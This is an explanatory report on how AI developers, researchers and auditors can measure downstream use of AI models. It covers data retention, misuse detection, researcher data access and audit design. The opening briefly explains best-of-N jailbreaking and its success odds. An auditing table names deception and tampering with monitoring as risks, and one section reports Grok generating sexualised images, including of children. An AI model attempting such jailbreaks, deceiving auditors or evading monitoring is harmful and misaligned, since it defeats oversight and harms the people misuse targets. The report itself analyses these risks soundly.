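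Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Detecting this pattern requires a system that keeps the requests, because a filter that checks each one and then discards it cannot connect the 300 attempts to one person.

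By default, the rule barred all Anthropic employees from reading the stored text. If automated systems flagged text as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and the system recorded each access in a log that they could not alter.

Many customers still objected. Anthropic had expected them to, and had warned that the rule could hurt its business, especially if rivals did not adopt a similar one, according to Metz's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the customers' reasons. A company that lets another party hold its data has to tell its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. Help Net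 Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) says the customers objected to Anthropic being the reviewer, since they already review such material themselves.

OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company accepted that serious risks may show only across several interactions but promised to look for them without keeping the content. Its system, Private Safety Processing, works roughly as follows:

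1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity level but none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records.

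As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because the law requires the company to report such material.

The name "zero data retention" is a little misleading here. The host retains nothing it can read, but somebody has to retain the text for the system to find a pattern. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

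Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the data. It gave eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until the new system was ready. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part. The consultation did not include the people whose details appear in the prompts.

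A public beta opened on 23 November. Metz reports that customers who use it must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but in their own cloud storage and under their own keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data for about 15 minutes. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that when the software finds a possible attack, it creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts.

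The June rule is still in effect. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists 30 days of retention as the default for six models, including two that it added on 9 November. Only customers who qualify for the new system or the temporary exemption can avoid it.

### Who can investigate, appeal and check

A security company might use a model to test a client's network with the client's permission. An automated system would detect someone probing for weaknesses and raise an alert.

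Under Anthropic's June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open the transcripts and might find the client's permission there. The customer would not have to send anything, but an outsider would have read its client's secrets.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only an alert's type and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer can share the relevant content with OpenAI. An innocent customer may therefore have to give up the privacy it signed up for or accept the penalty. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms.

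Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the customer a larger role. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and, as Abdullahi describes it, reports back to Anthropic, which also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. The security company could clear itself without showing anyone the transcripts, but so could a dishonest company. The customer also has to employ people who can review the transcripts, which is easier for a bank than for a 30-person software firm.

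| | Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer |
| What the developer learns from an alert | Approved reviewers can read the flagged text | Category and severity | That an alert exists, and data about it, but no text |
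| Who investigates | The developer | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, which reports back |
| How the customer can contest an alert | It can explain text that reviewers can already read | It can share the text with OpenAI | It can report its own findings |
| What the customer can check | Logs of access to its data, if eligible | Its own storage and the full alerts | Its own storage, keys and access logs |

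In every column, "customer" means the company that has the contract with the host, which for the CV product is the seller. The 40 employers would depend on the seller for any record of what the model did with their applicants' CVs, and the applicants would depend on the employers. "Customer-controlled storage" gives neither group control of those records. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its temporary exemption, which it offers for customers' own internal business applications. A product for outside buyers needs separate terms.

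The checks in the table's last row concern privacy. A bank can check its access log to see who has opened its storage, but the log can't show how many attacks the scans missed. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period of traffic its system analyses at once, which matters because an attacker could spread requests over a longer one. Anthropic also argues that it must keep data for a "meaningful" time, without showing that 30 days is the right length.

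Outsiders can check less than customers can. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that when OpenAI announced its system, nobody else could test the claim that it finds patterns without any employee reading the text. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and by late November its documentation referred readers to an appendix of that paper. Experts can use a white paper to look for flaws in the design, but someone independent would have to inspect the running system to find out whether it follows that design.

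*Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, claims that such designs can give stronger guarantees than a written policy can, and that others can audit those guarantees. It also lists unsolved challenges, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a challenge because the company may be running a different version of the scanning software a week after an expert inspects it.

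OpenAI is now testing a stricter safeguard called Private Inference, which entered a closed trial in November. The model would process prompts inside isolated hardware, so that OpenAI could not see them even during processing. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares the approach to the one Apple uses for Siri requests in the cloud. If this approach became common, developers would lose sight of much business use. Any study of that use would have to run inside the same protected hardware or rely on customers' records.

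### A customer that refuses scrutiny

These systems work best when the customer is the victim, because the alert reaches someone with a reason to act. Anthropic gives stolen passwords and access keys as a main reason for monitoring, and a bank wants to know if its key has been stolen. It also wants to know about a rogue employee, or an AI agent that breaks into a database nobody asked it to open.

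If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the wrongdoer. The developer then knows only the type of alert and whatever the customer chooses to report. The developer can close the account, but may have to do so without evidence that would convince anyone else.

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to an innocent customer but gives a guilty one time to stop or move elsewhere. This power also covers only what the customer sends after the withdrawal. Anthropic similarly reserves the right to change or withdraw its temporary exemption, including in response to misuse.

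A government can refuse to let a developer see how it uses a model more firmly than most customers can, and for better reasons. In 2024 Anthropic, the data analytics company Palantir and Amazon Web Services arranged to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir's platform, on Amazon's servers. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were in open dispute over the limits the company sets on military use. Such limits concern the purpose of the use, which is the hardest thing for a developer to see. A request to summarise 500 messages and list the people they mention reads much the same whether the messages come from a foreign army or from the agency's own citizens. If the work is classified, the developer's staff may not be allowed to see even the request.

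Palantir is in a similar position to the seller in the CV example. A company in that position may know more than the developer about what the agency does with the model, but it has little to gain from telling the developer, since the agency is its customer. A developer that wants to enforce its limits could ask for a contractual right to question the agency, or build refusals into the model. Refusals work only if the model can recognise the forbidden use from the text, and if it can't, the developer has to rely on what the customer says.

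The agency should still keep records. An inspector general or a congressional committee can have the clearance that a developer's staff lack, and can ask what the agency used the model for. They can get a useful answer only if the agency kept its prompts, the model's output and a note of what officers did with it.

### Which records, and for how long

The dispute between Anthropic, OpenAI and their customers was about catching attackers, and the new systems store only the data needed to do that. Anthropic's scans look for attempts to build cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The scans would miss an unfair hiring tool even if all its prompts were stored, as would the categories in the company's misuse report.

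Thirty days is also too short for most other harms. An applicant whom the software ranks near the bottom in March may not suspect anything until she talks with others in the summer. By then, a company that keeps records for only the required 30 days will have deleted the ranking. Gogia warns that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record for businesses, and that OpenAI has never claimed it was. A company that turns it on still has record-keeping to do.

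The deployer is better placed to keep records of harms like these, because the prompt is of little use without the result. An employer can store the CV, the ranking, the recruiter's decision and the software version together, and it usually already has a lawful reason to hold the applicant's details. The host would have to collect hiring decisions from thousands of companies that don't want to share them. It would then hold a far more dangerous store of personal data than any single employer does, because one breach could expose everyone's records.

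The weakness is that the deployer would be keeping the evidence against itself, and could delete a damaging month of records or alter a ranking before anyone asked. The host can make that harder without reading or keeping the text. For each request, it could store the time, the model version and a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if any character does. An investigator could then compare the employer's files with the host's list to see whether any were missing or different. The list would reveal how many requests the seller made, which the host already knows for billing.

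The seller would have to take part too, because it adds its own instructions to every request before passing it from the employer to the host. An employer that saved only what appeared on the recruiter's screen could not reproduce the text that the model received, so its files would not match the hashes. The seller could solve this by giving each employer a full copy of its requests, including the system prompt, but many sellers regard their system prompts as trade secrets. The seller could instead keep the prompts and give each employer a reference number for every ranking, which an investigator could use to match the prompts to the employer's records.

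## Can independent researchers measure use without depending on the companies?

A company with good records can still choose not to study them or not to publish what it finds. An independent researcher is an outside person or group that asks its own questions about use and publishes the answers without certifying anyone. Such researchers have less to lose from a bad result, but they start with no records. They can ask a company for access, ask users for their chat histories, or collect an AI system's public output. Their independence depends on who draws the sample, who writes the questions and who can withhold the results.

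### Access granted by a company

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through its Insights tool, formerly called Clio. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

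According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Stanford, Oxford and METR each received results from their own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code sessions from before and after the release of a new model, to compare the two. No researcher saw a conversation. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them on Anthropic's servers for every conversation in the sample, and the researchers received descriptions of the resulting categories and the number of conversations in each.

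The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to improve accuracy, all about how the groups had described its method.

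The results are still early. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed.

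METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR compares Claude's estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI with how long it actually took. It checked these estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. But estimates can correlate with the true times and still all be double the true times, which would double the apparent speedup. That error would matter less when comparing models.

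### Why mistakes were hard to catch

The outside groups couldn't spend weeks revising their questions on real conversations, as Anthropic's own staff do, because Anthropic would have had to do another privacy review before showing them each new set of results. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text behind each category. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to real Claude conversations.

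Claude can give misleading answers when it has to answer a question for every conversation, even when the question doesn't apply. In an example from Anthropic, someone asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that a person who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. A "not applicable" option would help. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

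The category names can mislead too. Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to point out harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". The company therefore advises researchers not to judge how common a harm is by the size of such a category.

Anthropic also warns that its published accuracy figures for the tool cover questions about a conversation's topic. They don't cover questions about a user's emotions or Claude's behaviour, and the Oxford study depends on both. Claude rated both the user's mood and its own warmth, so part of the link between them could come from how the same model describes a friendly conversation.

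Anthropic's staff read every category before passing it on to the researchers. They altered or removed 1.9% of Stanford's categories, 3.33% of Oxford's (not counting the question they removed) and 1.8% of METR's. These contained 4.28%, 3.85% and 2.96% of the conversations, respectively. Most categories that described misuse reached the researchers, except those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding these is sensible, but a researcher studying how well the safeguards work would need them.

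The Imperial College London privacy audit covered the same data. Anthropic gave the auditors two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and offered more. The auditors identified no users, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because the description repeated the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially. That would protect users better but also hide more of the uncommon uses that researchers may be looking for.

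### How independent the pilot was

The three groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions. Anthropic chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It paid for the runs, drew the samples and made the final decision on what data to share. It says it did not steer the groups towards flattering findings. But a group that hopes to be invited again has some reason to propose a study the company will welcome.

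The choice of sample limited the pilot more than the review rights did. Anthropic excluded users of its Team, Enterprise and API services, so the CV product could not have appeared in the results, whatever the researchers asked.

Anthropic can also end the access by not running more studies, since all the computing takes place on its servers. It found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and is still deciding whether it can expand the programme. Anthropic has published the exact outputs each group received, so anyone can check whether the groups' conclusions follow from the categories, but not whether the categories fit the conversations.

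### Histories that users hand over

Researchers who collect conversations from users don't need the developer to approve their study. One such dataset, WildChat, contains roughly a million conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, explain that WildChat's users chose to use a non-standard interface, which probably attracted technical people. Each conversation is a single session from an anonymous user, so researchers can't follow one person over time.

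Their own study, which has the same title as the 2025 OpenAI working paper, uses complete chat histories. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks: 557 in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. Participants exported their whole history from ChatGPT, and a program on their own device removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. The researchers collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each participant's stated age and gender.

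Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, while work and coursework each made up about a fifth overall. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories, then used software to create new groups for each country. The new groups showed uses that OpenAI's broad categories had hidden. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Current affairs was the second-largest topic in Nigeria.

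They also checked whether people were moving from "asking" to "doing", as the title of OpenAI's August report suggests. For 449 people, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of "doing" fell by 3 percentage points and "asking" by 10.6, while "expressing", which they define as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, rose by 13.7.

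The last of these figures is shaky. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35% of those the software labelled "expressing" belonged in that category, although it caught 78% of the ones that did. If those rates hold throughout the data, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9% (20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). The growth may still be real. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the problem because they could read the conversations, which no group in Anthropic's pilot could do with those of real Claude users.

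Their sample has a strong bias of its own. Two-thirds of participants were men, the median age in Pakistan was 24, and many participants were students or lived partly on online piecework. This probably helps explain why earning money online was a leading topic in India and Pakistan. The study also misses people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report patterns among these participants and make no estimates for whole countries.

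The method still partly depends on OpenAI, because participants needed its export function and the researchers used an OpenAI model to apply categories that OpenAI and Anthropic had devised. European users have a stronger claim to their histories, because data protection law entitles them to a copy of their data, and another team has already collected ChatGPT histories that way. The researchers published their labels and code but not the conversations, because several years of them can identify a person even without a name. Other academics have to apply to see part of the text, so the researchers control who else can check their work.

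Data providers are another source. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the chat histories of 2,626 Americans whom one provider, Measure Protocol, had paid to share them. The study looked for moments in financial and health conversations when users had to repeat a question or ask what an answer meant. No single feature of the answers, such as length, explained these moments. The data covered both ChatGPT and Gemini, but Gemini supplied only about 4% of the financial conversations and 3% of the health ones.

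### Counting from outside

People who misuse an AI system are unlikely to donate evidence of it to researchers, but outsiders can count the results when they appear in public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were replying to women's photos and asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised versions. Grok posted the pictures on X, and outside groups showed the public how common they were.

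For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images generated by Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of the images, people wore very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief on the same data, adds that the group did not filter for particular content. Searching for words such as "bikini" would have inflated the 53% figure.

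The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated how many sexualised images Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

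The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. With a sample of 20,000, the estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images. Even if CCDH classed every image correctly, the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It used one AI model to pick out images of women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud's figures imply that roughly 43% of images showed women wearing very little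 (0.53 × 0.81). The dates and definitions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes a large error in either count less likely.

Particle News reports that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos and did not determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who asked for them, so none of these percentages is a count of victims.

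Outsiders could also check whether X had fixed the problem. AI Forensics' update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X restricted the feature. But people could still make images that were far more explicit on Grok's own website and app. Those images are private unless someone shares them, so researchers could not use the method that worked on X to measure how many there were.

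### What outsiders cover well

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares company and outside evaluations across many more models, although these evaluations cover the models themselves and not how people use them. The paper examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 means a report contained no evaluation of the topic, and 3 means it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Company reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

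The gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference between outside studies and developers' reports. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies topic by topic, so they found studies that had evaluated the topic, while a developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully someone reported an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

Outside evaluators had almost no information on the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned them. Only the companies hold that information. Outside evaluators also focused on models from the United States, followed by China. They may entirely miss a harmful product that has few users or no public output.

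The table compares the three routes, with the CV product as a test.

| | Anthropic's pilot | Histories from users | Counts of public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the sample | Anthropic | The researchers or a data provider, from people willing to share | The researchers, from what is public |
| Who writes the questions | The researchers, in a form the tool can handle | The researchers | The researchers |
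| Who can read the conversations | None of the researchers | The researchers | Anyone, if they are public |
| Who can hold back results | Anthropic, on four grounds | The researchers | The researchers |
| What could end the access | Anthropic stops running studies | The developer removes its export function, or users refuse | The output becomes private, or the platform blocks collection |
| What it could learn about the CV product | Nothing, because it excludes business customers | Nothing from applicants, who have no chat history to give | Nothing, because the rankings are private |

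### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from companies. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two routes to data that Article 40 gives researchers. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children, and to assess whether a company's measures against them are adequate. A national regulator, not the company, decides who qualifies. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profits, can obtain data that is already public on the service.

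The EU has applied these rules to a chatbot for the first time. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use Article 40 to obtain its data.

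It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT researchers will be able to study. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess, but they acknowledge the question is open. A researcher studying which news sites ChatGPT cites has a strong case, but one studying how often people ask it for medical advice may face a dispute over whether the law applies. Article 40(12) will probably help researchers less with ChatGPT than with a social network, since most ChatGPT conversations are private.

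AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, is already using vetted access under Article 40 to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. It is examining whether the summaries draw readers away from news sites.

AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under the Act to study AI-generated sexual images made without consent, a problem that extends well beyond Grok. X refused, using wording it had also sent to many other applicants, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. AI Forensics had copied public posts without waiting for X to agree, and published its first count four days after it finished collecting them.

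Even a broad reading of ChatGPT's designation would probably not cover the CV product, because the seller sends its requests to the host through an API and no applicant or recruiter opens ChatGPT. To find out whether the ranking rejects the right people, a researcher would still need the seller or some of the 40 employers to share their records.

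## What can third-party auditors verify, and who should pay them?

A company that refuses to share its records with a researcher may still open them to an auditor, because it can agree in advance on what the auditor will examine and because its customers may want an outside opinion before they buy. The company has usually already counted something or described a procedure, and the auditor tests whether outsiders can believe that count or description.

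*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation as an outsider directly measuring the properties of a system or company. Its definition of an audit includes both, but verification matters more for downstream use because no outsider can independently count a developer's traffic. The paper found that outsiders had verified little about AI companies, partly because the companies' claims were too vague to check.

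### An audit of one figure

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer announces that fewer than 0.1% of conversations on its service involve discrimination against a job applicant. The auditor would start by asking how the developer defined discrimination. Does a conversation count if a recruiter asks the model to drop everyone over 50 and it refuses? Does it count if the model ranks women lower without giving a reason? Nobody could recognise that second case from one conversation, so a definition limited to open requests would leave out the cases that applicants may worry about most. The unit of counting also affects the figure, because a request to rank 200 CVs might count as one conversation, just like a request for a recipe.

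The auditor next checks the sampling frame, the list of conversations from which the developer drew its sample. Suppose discrimination occurs in 0.05% of 8 million chats and 0.5% of 2 million business requests, for an overall rate of 0.14%. A developer that sampled only the chats would publish a rate of about 0.05%, which is too low for the service as a whole. The auditor therefore has to find out what the list leaves out, such as business traffic, deleted conversations or customers with zero data retention.

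The auditor then checks the classifier that did the counting. Suppose the frame is sound and covers 10 million conversations, of which the classifier flagged 6,000, or 0.06%. The auditor's reviewers read 500 of these and agree that 400 involve discrimination, which suggests that about 4,800 of the 6,000 are real cases. The claim fails if the total reaches 10,000, which would mean the classifier missed 5,200 or more cases among the other 9,994,000 conversations, or about one in 1,900.

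An auditor can read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If reviewers read *n* of them and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To confirm the developer's claim, they would have to read about 5,800 conversations without finding a case. Even an honest developer whose classifier had missed only 2,600 cases would fail this test about 78% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one of them. A second, more sensitive classifier could pick out suspicious conversations for closer reading, but the auditor would still need to read some of the rest in case both classifiers miss the same things.

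The auditor should also repeat the count on a fresh sample from a month the developer didn't choose, because the developer may have adjusted its classifier until it worked well on the original sample. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. They also want auditors to confirm that the system they test is the one customers use.

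The developer might also claim that it acts on every case it finds. To check this, the auditor could pick 100 confirmed cases at random and look up when the classifier flagged each one, who reviewed it and what they decided. If 30 of them sat unread for a month, that claim is false even if the 0.1% figure is correct.

Almost 10,000 cases a month would be consistent with the claim, and the auditor can confirm the count without judging whether that many is acceptable.

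The result also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies often change their models, filters and instructions. They propose certificates that name the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, and lapse when those conditions change materially. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. A figure can also become wrong when the company changes nothing, because users' behaviour shifts. Tax questions to Claude, for example, surged just before the US deadline.

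### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) divides audits into three kinds. A governance audit examines how a company makes and supervises its decisions. A model audit tests the model before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model and the product's effects in use.

Only the application audit examines downstream use directly. For the CV product, a governance auditor could check whether the developer has a procedure for complaints about hiring tools, and a model auditor could give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Neither would learn how the seller's instructions affect the ranking or whether recruiters read past the twentieth CV. The audit of the 0.1% figure doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because it concerns use across a developer's whole service. It might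 find that discrimination is rare overall and miss one product where it is common.

Brundage and colleagues focus on developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its governance and computing hardware, because a safe model can become part of an unsafe product. Their proposal leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models, so neither the seller of the CV product nor the 40 employers would face an audit. They argue for focusing on developers because a developer's improvements benefit many products at once, and because nobody can fully trust an audit of a product if the underlying model is unaudited. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to exempt deployers. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and say high-risk settings also need assessments of particular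 deployments.

### What auditors would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
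| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
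| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only the first was achievable immediately. They thought the second could follow by mid-2026 and the others in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested enough.

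At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, which would not be enough to verify the 0.1% figure. The second level adds samples of training and testing logs, but Brundage and colleagues' outline doesn't list customers' conversations. An auditor of downstream use would probably have to negotiate access to those conversations separately, unless the audit reached the third level.

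Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest similar protections, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or letting only some of them see certain files. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested a method that protects both sides' information during an evaluation, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

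These protections work less well for conversations, because the secrets often belong to the developer's customers. A bank that won't let Anthropic's reviewers read its legal files probably won't let an auditor's reviewers read them either. If the bank encrypts the text with its own keys, the developer can't give the auditor access. The auditor would have to ask each customer, and the customers that refused might differ from those that agreed.

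### What outside assessors could do by the end of 2025

As of December 2025, the practice Brundage and colleagues described was still far from these proposals. Most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, like any other customer. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some companies updated the model partway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Contracts were confidential, and some developers didn't name the organisations that had tested their models.

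Most evaluators looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, or for a tendency to deceive. They seldom assessed how well a company detects misuse across many accounts, which is the kind of assessment closest to measuring use. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

METR, one of the groups in Anthropic's research pilot, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the published version can't judge.

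The shortage of auditors would limit any expansion of auditing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, about 15–20. They suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and automating more of the work. Several of the researchers work for organisations that do these assessments, including METR and Apollo, so they are arguing for more of the work they do themselves. Their estimate still seems plausible, and it covers only the frontier companies. A small seller of hiring software would struggle to find a qualified auditor, and probably could not afford $300,000 for the most basic audit.

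### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for most outside assessment. A company that chooses its own auditor can replace one who reports unfavorable findings. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying the audit firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could have lost both fees by issuing a harsh opinion.

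An experiment in India shows how much this can distort results, and that the distortion can be avoided. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they hire and pay. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

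Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
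- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. In the back-checks, 59% of these plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

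Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer readings within the limits at plants under the new rules. So the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

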